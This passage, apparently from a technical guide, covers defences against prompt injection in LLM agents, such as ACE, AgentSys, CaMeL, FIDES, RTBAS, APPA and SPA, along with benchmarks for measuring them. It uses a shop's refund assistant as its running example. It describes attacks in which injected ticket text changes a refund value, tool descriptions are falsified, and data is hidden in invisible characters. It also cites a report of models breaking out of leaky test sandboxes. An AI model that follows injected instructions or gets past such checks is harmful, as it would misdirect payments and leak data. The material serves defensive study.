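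In the abstract stage, an LLM reads only the user's request and, optionally, some trusted background information about the system. It invents tools for the task, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types. For the refund, these might be `TicketReader`, `OrderFinder` and `RefundIssuer`. It then writes a program that calls these tools, in a restricted form of Python that allows conditions and loops.

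The concrete stage matches each invented tool with an installed one. ACE compares the embeddings of their descriptions and discards the tools that are too different. Another LLM then checks whether each remaining tool could do the job, and converts the inputs and outputs if their formats differ. ACE evaluates every pair separately, so Quick Ride's description can't affect the decision about Metro Hail. If several combinations would work, ACE gives priority to one that needs fewer privileges. Before anything runs, it also checks where data would go. In one example from the paper, it rejects a program that would pass bank details to an email tool cleared only for personal data.

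In the execution stage, each tool runs in its own sandboxed container. A trusted process passes data between containers and checks its type. When Quick Ride returned an instruction instead of a number for a fare request, ACE reported a type error for Quick Ride and the correct fare for Metro Hail.

Li and colleagues ran ACE on the 1,054 InjecAgent attacks, and in no case did it call the attacker's tool. For comparison, they tested a version of the small Mistral-7B model trained with StruQ, a method that teaches the model itself to distinguish instructions from data, and 7% of the attacks succeeded. ACE's ability to complete the user's own request depended heavily on the models:

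| Models in ACE | Found a suitable tool | Then ran without error | Used the right tool successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

With GPT-4o, nearly all the failures occurred in matching, because the model plans without tool descriptions and has to guess what kinds of tools the user has installed. The shop could reduce such failures by using the trusted background information to list the kinds of tools it offers, as long as its own developers write the list.

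These scores leave out some failures. The tools in InjecAgent are simple simulations, and a request counted as successful if the right tool ran, even if the answer was wrong. The security score counted only calls to the attacker's tool, so a planned call with a falsified argument wouldn't have lowered it. ACE also scored above 80% on a set of more realistic tool-use tasks.

### AgentSys: choosing the next step along the way

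Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If an employee asks why a parcel never arrived, the next step may depend on whether the courier reports a wrong address, a customs problem or a theft. A program could include a branch for each possibility, but only if the planner predicts them all.

AgentSys, the system from Wen and colleagues, lets its main agent choose one call at a time but keeps raw tool replies out of that agent's context. Before each call, the main agent has to declare the format of the answer it wants. For a courier's page this might be:

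```
{ "status": string, "last_location": string, "delivery_attempts": number }
```

A temporary worker agent receives the page, this format and a list of earlier calls. It sees neither the employee's request nor the conversation. It fills in the fields and returns them to the main agent, which decides what to do next. The page is discarded with the worker, so an instruction injected into it can't remain in the context for the rest of the task.

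A worker may need other tools to fill in its fields. If one of those tools could change something, an LLM validator has to approve the call. The validator is given the user's request and the list of calls, but no tool replies. If it rejects the call, another LLM removes from the page anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

AgentSys's separation is less strict than CaMeL's. The main agent accepts any answer that is valid JSON, even if the fields differ from the ones it declared. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, a text field such as `status` can still contain an attacker's words, which then enter the main agent's context. The validator doesn't check the main agent's own calls. When it checks a worker's call, it reads arguments written by a model that may already have followed an injected instruction. A shop that used AgentSys would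 therefore still need its policy check, and should replace text fields with numbers or choices from a fixed list wherever it can.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with several other systems on AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-4o mini:

| System | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
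| Progent | 7.17% | 63.42% | 47.04% |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
| IsolateGPT | 0% | 6.25% | 6.39% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Wen and colleagues blame the rigid paths that CaMeL and IsolateGPT impose. They think AgentSys gained slightly because its main agent has less irrelevant text to read.

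The numbers for the other systems come from the developers of a competing one, though, and a small model may be especially bad at writing complete programs. Progent shows how much the model matters: its own developers had earlier measured a far lower attack success rate on the same benchmark with GPT-4o. IsolateGPT's result is also hard to reconcile with the tests by Wu and colleagues, which used GPT-4 and different tasks and found that isolation did not reduce functionality. IsolateGPT's attack success rate of zero is weak evidence of security here, because an agent that can hardly complete any task will rarely complete the attacker's.

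AgentSys tests its design with different parts removed. With isolated workers but neither of the two LLM-based checks (the validator and the removal of instructions), the attack success rate was 2.19%. With both checks but no isolation, it was 8.62%, so isolation contributed more to security. The checks did help with ordinary work, because without them the agent completed only 56.10% of tasks when nobody attacked it.

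For a payment tool, the difference between 0.78% and zero matters more than it may seem. CaMeL's interpreter can't run a call that isn't in the program, no matter how the ticket is worded. AgentSys depends on how models behave in the cases its structure doesn't cover, so a new model or a better attack could raise its rate.

### Untrusted values in a trusted plan

A fixed program prevents new calls, but the ticket still supplies some of the values. If the ticket mentions both a 40-euro kettle and a 90-euro toaster, an injected instruction could make the quarantined model return the toaster's line number. The call would still be in the program, the order would belong to the right customer, and the value would have the correct type.

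An attacker who controls only the values passed to tool calls can sometimes do almost as much as one who chooses the calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still change the values so that the assistant finds confidential files and moves them to a public network drive. In another of their examples, a quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and hides private data in invisible characters. The privileged model never reads the draft, so it can't detect the hidden data, and an employee who approves the message might not notice it either.

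The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends restricting what the quarantined model can return and adding ordinary precautions, such as confirmation for sensitive actions, to every agent. The refund program restricts the model's output by using an email template. For the toaster, the shop has to rely on the confirmation prompt that appears for refunds over 50 euros and shows the item and price. An employee who compares the prompt with the ticket can see that the customer complained about a kettle.

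### False descriptions and wrong plans

Separating the planner from the ticket doesn't help if the planner relies on a false tool description, such as when the file tool is described as a search tool but deletes the file.

ACE addresses part of this problem. A tool's description can't change the abstract plan or push out a competing tool, but it still determines which invented tools the real tool can replace. On the ASB benchmark, ACE called an attacker's tool in 3 of 2,000 trials, although the injected text had no influence. In one, a user asked about the risks of investing in a new sector, and the attacker's tool description offered market analysis.

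Li and colleagues don't count these as security failures because the tool was suitable for the request. That is fair in a test of resistance to prompt injection, but in real use the user's question would have gone to an attacker who only had to write a plausible description. ACE's data checks and containers can limit what the tool receives. An earlier version of the paper also suggests preferring tools signed by trusted providers, which would help more, because a signature doesn't depend on how well the description reads. Even then, someone has to check the description against the code.

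### Tasks that resist planning

The strongest objection to fixed plans is that people use agents because they can't specify every step in advance. An agent that analyses a database might need to read its first result to determine whether it has answered the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that their safer design for this task prevents the agent from doing this. Li and colleagues designed ACE for single requests and left longer conversations to future work.

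Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, answer that the flexibility creates the danger. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower tasks. They also argue that many tasks need less flexibility than people assume. An email assistant's choice and order of actions, for example, should very rarely depend on what a stranger has written.

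This is convincing for a request such as "send today's schedule to my boss", but less so for "reply with the information the sender is asking for", where the email has to influence what the assistant looks up. A program can fix the recipient and leave open what to look up, but it can't distinguish a reasonable question from one that tries to extract secrets. Wen and colleagues accept weaker separation in exchange for an agent that can adapt to such tasks.

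The support assistant's developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because refund tickets nearly always need the same four calls. The developer can write the program once, test it and use it for every refund ticket. The quarantined reader is then the only model involved, so no small model can write a bad plan, and the shop doesn't pay for a new plan with each ticket.

Some refund tickets won't fit any of the reader's options, perhaps because the customer wants half the price back or has mixed up two orders. Suppose the reader returns `none_of_these` for 100 of the 1,000 tickets a month (an invented figure). The assistant that handles these 100 should be able to read the ticket and draft an answer for an employee, but should have no access to `issue_refund` or `send_email`. If these tickets went to a more flexible assistant with all five tools, an attacker could reach that less protected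 assistant by writing an unusual ticket.

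## Tracking labels on data as it moves between components

When a program combines values, CaMeL's interpreter has to give the result a tag that reflects all of them. For example, if the quarantined model reads a ticket and a private record together, the tag on its answer has to reflect both. Under the rules of information-flow control, the system labels data, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before data leaves the system or triggers an action.

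### Two rules from the 1970s

In 1973, D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula published a secrecy rule that allows data to go only to places cleared to receive it. K. J. Biba's 1977 rule forbids untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines the two rules by allowing data to flow to a destination only if the destination is at least as well protected as the data and the data is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

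The support assistant needs both rules. Bell and La Padula's rule forbids sending a customer's address to a search company, even if nobody has attacked the system. If the assistant pays a refund because a ticket contained an injected instruction, it breaks Biba's rule, even if no secret leaves the shop.

A label is a pair:

`L = (R, t)`

R is the set of people and companies that may read the data, and t is either trusted or untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use sets of readers like this because software can compare them with the recipients of an email. When a program combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels:

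`(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))`

When a component combines two inputs, only someone who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both inputs are. For example, if staff and the customer may read the customer's record, but only staff may read the notes on refund fraud, then only staff may read a text based on both.

Before a tool call, the host tests this condition:

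`Q ⊆ R and t ≥ t_min`

Q is the set of recipients of the data in the call. R and t come from the combined label of everything that influenced the call, and t_min is the lowest level of trust that the tool accepts. For `issue_refund` that level is "trusted", while `read_ticket` accepts any level.

Any text in an LLM's context can influence its output, so the cautious rule is to give the output the combined label of everything in the context.

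### The support assistant with labels

In the table below, S stands for the shop's staff and the companies that process its payments and mail, and C stands for the customer who wrote ticket 4417. `get_customer` returns only order lines, delivery dates and earlier refunds, which the shop records itself.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Host's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
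| 1. The employee asks the assistant to deal with the ticket | (anyone, trusted) | (anyone, trusted) | No call to check |
| 2. The model calls `read_ticket` | ({S, C}, untrusted) | ({S, C}, untrusted) | Allows the call |
| 3. The model calls `get_customer` | ({S, C}, trusted) | ({S, C}, untrusted) | Allows the call |
| 4. The model proposes `search_web` | None | ({S, C}, untrusted) | Refuses, because the search company isn't in {S, C} |
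| 5. The model proposes `issue_refund` | None | ({S, C}, untrusted) | Refuses, because the context is untrusted |

The trusted record in step 3 doesn't make the context trusted again, because the context still contains the ticket. An email to the customer would pass the test on readers, but it would pass the test on trust only if the shop allows messages to customers from an untrusted context.

The permission rules from the earlier example would have allowed this 40-euro refund, because they compare the call with the shop's records and don't take into account where the values came from. The label check does. In this form it makes the assistant safe but useless for refunds, because it blocks the legitimate refund for the kettle along with any refund that an injected instruction might cause.

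### Releasing one value from the ticket

The shop can fix this by keeping the ticket out of the planner's context, as in the CaMeL program. The planner receives the ticket type, which shows that the task is a refund.

1. The host stores the ticket and the customer's record as variables and shows the planner only their names, `#ticket` and `#record`. The planner's context stays trusted.
2. Ordinary code numbers the customer's recent order lines, say from 1 to 7. A quarantined model reads the ticket and the list, and returns one of these numbers, or 0 if none fits. The host stores the answer as `#item`, with the label ({S, C}, untrusted).
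3. The planner proposes `issue_refund` with `#item` in place of the order and line. No text from the ticket has influenced the choice of tool.
4. A release rule lets `issue_refund` accept an untrusted item if it is a number from the list that the code built for this customer. The host looks up the order and line, and runs the usual policy check.

Santos-Grueiro writes the principle behind step 4 as a formula:

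`W ↛ X unless W → D → X`

W is text that an attacker could have written, X is a protected field of a tool call, and D is a release that trusted code has issued for that one field. Because each release covers only one field, the refund's `reason` needs its own release rule. A schema check can't replace the release, which permits a number that the model chose after reading a stranger's text to determine what the shop refunds.

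The ticket can contribute at most three bits of information to this field, which has eight possible answers, but that is still enough to change the answer from the kettle to the toaster.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES that handles much of this automatically. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't make the context's label stricter and hides the rest in variables. For an email, the planner might see the date and the sender, but only a variable name in place of the body. The original dual-LLM pattern also hides data that the planner could have read safely.

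The planner can pass a variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it with a function called `inspect`. Opening it puts the text in the context and changes the context's label. FIDES can also record an answer's type in the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit, and reject untrusted text, which could contain instructions. For example, the planner needs only a yes or no to find out whether any new email asks for a meeting.

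FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for a given series of steps, the values the system writes to public places don't depend on secret data. An observer may still learn something from which steps the system takes. Suppose the assistant emails a standard refusal to any customer mentioned in the fraud notes. The email contains nothing from the notes, but the customer can guess that the notes mention them. To stop such implicit flows completely, the system would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible action after reading anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

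FIDES was tested with GPT-4o on the 97 tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. Excluding results that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES. When FIDES ran with its label checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening variables that contained an attack.

An ordinary agent with label checks also stopped every attack, so the advantage of FIDES has to be in how much work it can still do. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

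| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES's average task completion rate across the four areas was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with the same checks, but 34 points lower than that of the agent without any checks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES led the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points. Some of the failures are intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names.

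The tested version didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to fixed types, since few of the benchmark's tasks needed it. The results therefore don't show how well releases like the shop's `#item` work.

### Label creep

Under the rule for combining labels, a label can only become stricter, so one untrusted or secret input restricts everything that follows. This problem is known as label creep. If the employee finishes with the kettle and then asks in the same session how long parcels take to reach Norway, the host refuses the web search because a customer's ticket is still in the context. In the FIDES test, label creep cut the ordinary agent's success with Slack messages from 93.3% to 20.0%.

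Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because the context has too few permitted readers or too little trust, the agent can't make it pass by reading more. Starting a new context for each ticket limits the problem but doesn't help within a ticket.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

The question about Norway has nothing to do with the ticket. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, use this kind of irrelevance to slow label creep. Their system takes these steps before each call:

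1. A screener estimates which parts of the conversation the next call depends on.
2. The system combines the labels of those parts only.
3. It masks every part whose label is stricter than the result.
4. The model writes the call from what remains. If the call would break the policy, the system asks the user.

The researchers built two screeners. One is a language model that names the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that bases its decision on attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects a model's output. The network was right in 81% of its test cases.

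That would be far too unreliable if security depended on it, but step 3 prevents the model from using anything the screener left out. If the screener wrongly leaves out the ticket, the system masks it, and the assistant may fail the task for lack of information. If an injected instruction causes the screener to include the ticket, the label becomes untrusted and the user has to spend time on a prompt.

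On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent: about 10% fewer when it used the language-model screener and 7.4% fewer when it used the attention screener. It did worst on Slack tasks, where its success rate fell to 22% with one screener and 33% with the other, because many of these tasks require acting on text from untrusted websites. During the benchmark, RTBAS skipped suspicious calls instead of asking for approval, so a real user could recover some of these tasks by approving the calls.

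Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks to test for accidental leaks of private data. Asking before every call led to unnecessary prompts in 30% of them. The language-model screener reduced that to 8%, but in 11% of cases the system masked private data and carried on when it should have asked. Screening roughly doubles the time and price of a task. With the language-model screener, a banking task took 9.7 seconds instead of 4.4 and cost 3.2 cents instead of 1.5.

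### Recovering after a refusal

APPA, which ties each approval to one exact call, handles label creep without ever loosening the rule for combining labels. When it refuses a call, it lists the permitted ways to make the call possible. The agent may have to complete an earlier step, such as recording a legal clearance before it sends contract terms, get an approval for this call, or use an approved program that removes private details. It can also do the risky reading in a child branch.

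A child branch is a copy of the agent's context that starts with the same label. If the child reads the ticket, its context becomes untrusted, but the parent's label doesn't change. The parent decides beforehand what form the child's answer can take, such as yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a fixed list, but never free text. After the child answers, the system discards its conversation. As in the shop's repair, an attacker could make the child return a false value, so somebody has to decide which returned values the parent may trust. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions the child has taken, such as sending an email.

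APPA also covers a case that simpler label checks miss. One tool in its tests reads a confidential legal packet and emails it in a single call. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so a check of the current label would let the email go to anyone. APPA adds the reply's expected label to the current label and checks the combined label before the call runs.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. APPA completed 87% to 91% of the runs on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios. On AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, it completed 64% to 77%, compared with 83% to 98% for unprotected agents.

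The most useful result for a designer is that a system that only refuses can be as secure as the full APPA system and still fail at most of its work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88.0% of the Bench-Corp runs, but only 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the recovery plans. No attack succeeded against either reduced version.

The researchers designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, which probably makes APPA's results look better. They compared APPA with FIDES, using FIDES policies they wrote themselves. Attacks succeeded against FIDES in 26% to 35% of the Bench-Corp runs, but these policies lacked rules that the scenarios needed, such as rules specifying exactly who may receive a document, so the comparison is weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with a suitable policy.

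The evaluation left out AgentDojo because its attacks no longer work on current models. GPT-5.6 Luna, without any defence, followed none of the injected instructions in 160 runs of office tasks. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo with a recent model is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

### Labels that last from one request to the next

With memory, the same problem develops more slowly. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Tuesday's session may look clean, as did the earlier session in which the support assistant loaded a note based on a customer's ticket.

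The SPA system saves each result as a value, a label and a description. Monday's planner writes the description before any tool runs. On Tuesday, the planner sees only that description and writes a complete plan, again before any tool runs. If the plan loads the saved invoice, the value keeps its original label. The account number is still labelled untrusted, so the payment fails the check.

SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it. It also covers implicit flows that FIDES allows, because every step inside a condition inherits the label of the condition. If the fraud notes determine whether an email goes out, SPA gives the email the same secrecy label as the notes. When a plan fails, SPA stops instead of letting the planner try again, so that an attacker can't influence a series of revised plans.

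Girrens and Wang used GPT-5.4 nano for their tests. They ran the original AgentDojo tasks and a version that splits each task into several requests:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

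In the single-request test, planning before reading already stopped nearly all the attacks. The label checks stopped the remaining four out of 949, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Although these figures alone would hardly justify the checks, the attacks barely tested the danger SPA is meant to prevent, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge. Even when they let later planners read the saved values directly, the attack success rate rose only to 0.6%.

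Keeping the saved values hidden only slightly reduced how often the agent reused them. When an earlier request had saved a needed result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them.

SPA's rule is too strict for the support assistant. It sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's inputs and treats any answer based on an untrusted ticket as untrusted. It would therefore reject every plan that refunds an item identified from the ticket, unless the shop let `issue_refund` accept untrusted input in general. The shop needs limited releases and trust requirements for single arguments from the start, but Girrens and Wang suggest these as future work.

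### Where the labels come from

All four systems assume that somebody has labelled the data correctly. For their benchmark, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This is a clean way to test the enforcement, but a shop has no list of future attacks. In one RTBAS test, a possible injection was in text the user had written. That text was labelled as trusted, so RTBAS didn't track it.

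The shop could make a similar mistake if a developer later adds the delivery note, which customers write themselves, to the output of `get_customer` without changing the tool's label. The label was correct when the tool returned only data that the shop recorded. Now an instruction in the note enters the context as trusted text, and every later check works as designed but allows the refund. Labelling each field separately makes this less likely, because the developer has to choose a label for the new field.

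Data can also lose its label as it passes between two tools. Zhong and colleagues describe one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send a secret to its own user and read it back without the secret label. The check also fails when a tool has an undeclared side effect. For example, the host would have approved an email to the customer, and `postmark-mcp` would still have copied it to a stranger.

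A shop can start using APPA before it has labelled everything. APPA labels data from an unlabelled tool "unknown" and lets the agent work with it. When a sensitive call depends on that data, an approved program has to assign a proper label, within a limit set in advance. If no such program exists, APPA refuses the call. The shop could therefore begin with the tools that make payments and send email.

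When tools come from outside suppliers, the host also needs a common format for labels. MCP's four hints describe a tool, but a label has to describe a particular reply, because the same search tool may return the shop's own page one time and a stranger's the next. The proposal SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is meant to provide this format. GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into the problem in their own products. In March 2026, the MCP project listed it as a draft, and the working group still had to decide whether annotations belong on tool replies at all.

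Even if MCP adopts the proposal, a host must treat these labels as cautiously as the four hints, because a malicious server could falsely label its replies as trusted. The shop can label its own tools without waiting for the proposal, because MCP tools already have a `_meta` field for private additions. The shop can put labels there that its own host can read, though other companies' hosts will ignore them.

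### Harm that the labels permit

Correct labels stop only the flows that the policy forbids. Like the permission rules, they can't detect a customer's lie about a broken kettle. They also can't detect a bad decision based on permitted data. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines from the planner because they were untrusted, and the planner never opened them. It classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without violating any policy.

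A release rule can be wrong too. If the shop's rule accepted any five-digit order number instead of a number from the customer's own list, the label check would let an injected instruction choose another customer's order. The policy check on the call would still catch this, so it is worth keeping both checks. Developers should review release rules as carefully as the payment code, because each one is a deliberate exception to Biba's rule.

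Some attacks don't need a tool call. For example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES, but they excluded injections that only changed the text of an answer, as well as Slack messages that their policy allowed. FIDES's standard policies also treat the answer to the user as harmless, though a developer can have FIDES check answers too. A host that displays links or images should turn this check on, because links and images can leak data, as EchoLeak showed.

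The shop sends unusual tickets to an assistant that only drafts replies for an employee. Suppose a ticket leads the assistant to write, falsely, that a team leader has already approved the refund. The employee believes this and makes the payment, so the host has no tool call to check. SPA can black out whatever on the screen violates its rules, but a rule against untrusted text would hide the ticket from the employee who has to read it. It is more practical to display the label, by marking which sentences are based on the customer's text, and to show approvals only from the shop's own records.

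## Testing the system and keeping it as designed

The support assistant now has checks in its tools, permission rules in its host and labels on its data. A developer can test some of its properties without a language model because they depend only on this code, such as the rule that no customer gets back more than the monthly limit. Other properties depend on how the model reads a ticket, and a developer can learn about them only by running the model many times and counting the results.

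### Testing the code without the model

An invariant is a property that should hold whatever the model proposes. To test one, the developer replaces the model with a short program that proposes forbidden calls. The host handles these calls exactly as it would the model's.

| Invariant | What the program proposes | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds above the monthly limit | Refunds on ten 90-euro items for one customer | The payments stay within the limit |
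| No refund on another customer's order | Order 61873 while ticket 4417 is open | No money moves |
| No second refund on the same item | Two identical calls at the same moment | The customer receives one payment |
| No customer record in a web query | Searches that contain a name or address, in several spellings | The search service receives nothing |
| No call without a rule | A call to a newly connected tool | The tool's server receives nothing |
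| One approval covers one exact call | A different order line after the employee has approved | The employee sees a new prompt |

The third column refers to test copies of the outside services, because a faulty host could report a refusal and make the payment anyway. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores runs in a similar way, using fixed functions to inspect a simulated inbox or bank account before and after each run. The researchers decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

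AgentDojo also lists the tool calls that solve each user task. The shop can write such lists for ordinary refunds and have the program propose those calls too. The tests will then catch a rule that blocks the kettle refund as well as one that allows a forbidden refund.

Since no model is involved, the program can try thousands of random combinations of orders and customers in a few minutes, and the results stay valid when the shop changes models. Passing these tests still doesn't prove the invariant, because the developer may have overlooked a way around the check. It helps to delete each rule temporarily and confirm that its test then fails, since a test that passes without the rule isn't testing it.

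The barriers around the system need testing too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that supposedly closed test environments had live internet access, and that its models broke into the systems of three real organizations as a result. Anthropic adds that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A failed connection is stronger evidence of isolation than a setting that reads "no network", so the shop should run a program inside each sandbox that tries to reach an outside address, and another inside the test environment that tries to reach the real payment service.

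### Measuring the model's behaviour

For everything else, the developer runs the real assistant on test tickets, some ordinary and some with injected instructions, and reports these measures together:

- Task success is the share of tickets that the assistant handles correctly, both without attacks and during them.
- The attack success rate comes from the tickets with injected instructions.
- Legitimate calls refused is the share of necessary calls that the host blocks.
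- Approvals per task is the average number of prompts that a person has to answer.
- Added time and cost compare the assistant with a version that lacks the protections.

A low attack success rate can go with few completed tasks, as it did for IsolateGPT on AgentDojo. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, tested 13 models. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate, 19.01%, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them, and 56.44% of the attacks on it succeeded. The researchers combine the two measures into one score:

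`score = task success × (1 − attack success rate)`

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the highest score, 43.56%. A model that completed 44% of the tasks and resisted every attack would score about the same, but a shop choosing a model for payments would find the two very different. It is better to report task completion and attack resistance separately.

Even task success and attack success rate can be misleading when reported without the other measures. In this invented comparison, design A uses the fixed refund program and the four permission rules. Design B is a flexible assistant with all five tools, and an employee must approve every refund and email. The developer tests each design on 500 ordinary tickets and 300 with attacks.

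| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without attacks | 86% | 94% |
| Attack success rate when testers read every prompt | 1% | 0% |
| Attack success rate when testers approve everything | 2% | 15% |
| Legitimate calls refused | 3% | 1% |
| Approvals per ticket | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Added time per ticket, with 30 seconds for each prompt | 10 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Added model cost per ticket | 0.6 cents | 0.2 cents |

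Design A is the safer choice for payments because it depends much less on staff attention, although staff will have to handle more tickets themselves. Design B looks better in the first two rows, but its 0% attack success rate came from testers who knew they were looking for attacks. Staff with 100 prompts a day would probably read them less closely, so B's real rate would lie somewhere between 0% and 15%, depending on how tired they were.

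### How the common benchmarks work

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each case begins after the agent has called the user's tool. The agent receives a prepared reply containing the attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. In data theft cases, the agent must also send the data on.

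This makes the test easy to run, but it leaves out most of a real task. The agent doesn't have to plan, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether it finishes the user's work. The field of the reply that the attacker controls contains only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker could hide it in an ordinary complaint. Zhan and colleagues also tried adding one fixed sentence to reinforce each instruction. This raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 24% to 47% but lowered the rate against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. Results from a single wording are therefore a poor guide to attacks in general.

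AgentDojo lets the agent work through a whole task. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four environments. It pairs every attacker goal with every user task in the same environment, which gives 629 cases. A later version has 949 cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't achieve the goal when asked directly, a failed attack with that goal isn't evidence of a good defence.

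The shop can't rely on an average score, as one of Debenedetti and colleagues' results shows. They tested a defence in which the model chooses the tools for a task before reading any data. It cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only read data while the attacks needed to write it. In 17% of the cases, though, the user's task needed the same tools as the attack, so the defence couldn't help. It couldn't prevent undeserved refunds either, because the assistant needs `issue_refund` for honest tickets too.

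Agent Security Bench covers more kinds of attack. Its ten agents work in areas such as finance and online shopping, and the attacks can arrive through the user's prompt, tool replies, memory or the system prompt. The attacker adds one of 400 tools to the agent's list, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses it. These tools take no arguments, so the benchmark can't detect an attack that changes only the order number in a refund.

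Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found errors in all three benchmarks, including software bugs and misleading measures. Agent Security Bench, for example, counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool is harmless. The researchers then used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool replies. This simple defence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 57.69% to zero. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, which fits the later finding that GPT-5.6 Luna ignored AgentDojo's injections without any defence.

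### Newer benchmarks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the older tests reward defences that block too much. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, so a defence can score well by never allowing such changes. The test data also contains few third-party instructions that the agent should follow, such as "Please log in first" on a checkout page.

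AgentDyn has 60 tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life. All of them require replanning and include a helpful instruction. They are also longer:

| Benchmark | User tasks | Attack cases | Tools per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 17 | 1,054 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 50 | 400 | 3 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 97 | 629 | 19.87 | 3.49 |
| AgentDyn | 60 | 560 | 33.33 | 7.10 |

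Almost all of the ten defences that Li and colleagues tested on AgentDyn either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Some filters that look for injected instructions also removed helpful ones, and task success fell to nearly zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that in the same tests no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any model, but CaMeL also completed no tasks, even when there was no attack. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so this result may reflect missing policies more than a flaw in the design.

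*AutoDojo* generates attacks and sorts user tasks by how much the user leaves open. In 12 of AgentDyn's tasks the user leaves the action open, in 30 the user leaves only some of its details open, and in 18 the user leaves nothing open. A shop can usefully group its own results the same way. For example, "Deal with ticket 4417" leaves the action open, while choosing "refund" from a menu leaves open only the item and the reason.

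Newer tests still have weaknesses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it reviewed used template attacks that weren't adapted to the particular task. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) points out that InjecAgent and AgentDojo run an agent supplied by the benchmark, not one that people use. Their scores therefore don't cover the shop's own host, where most of its protections are.

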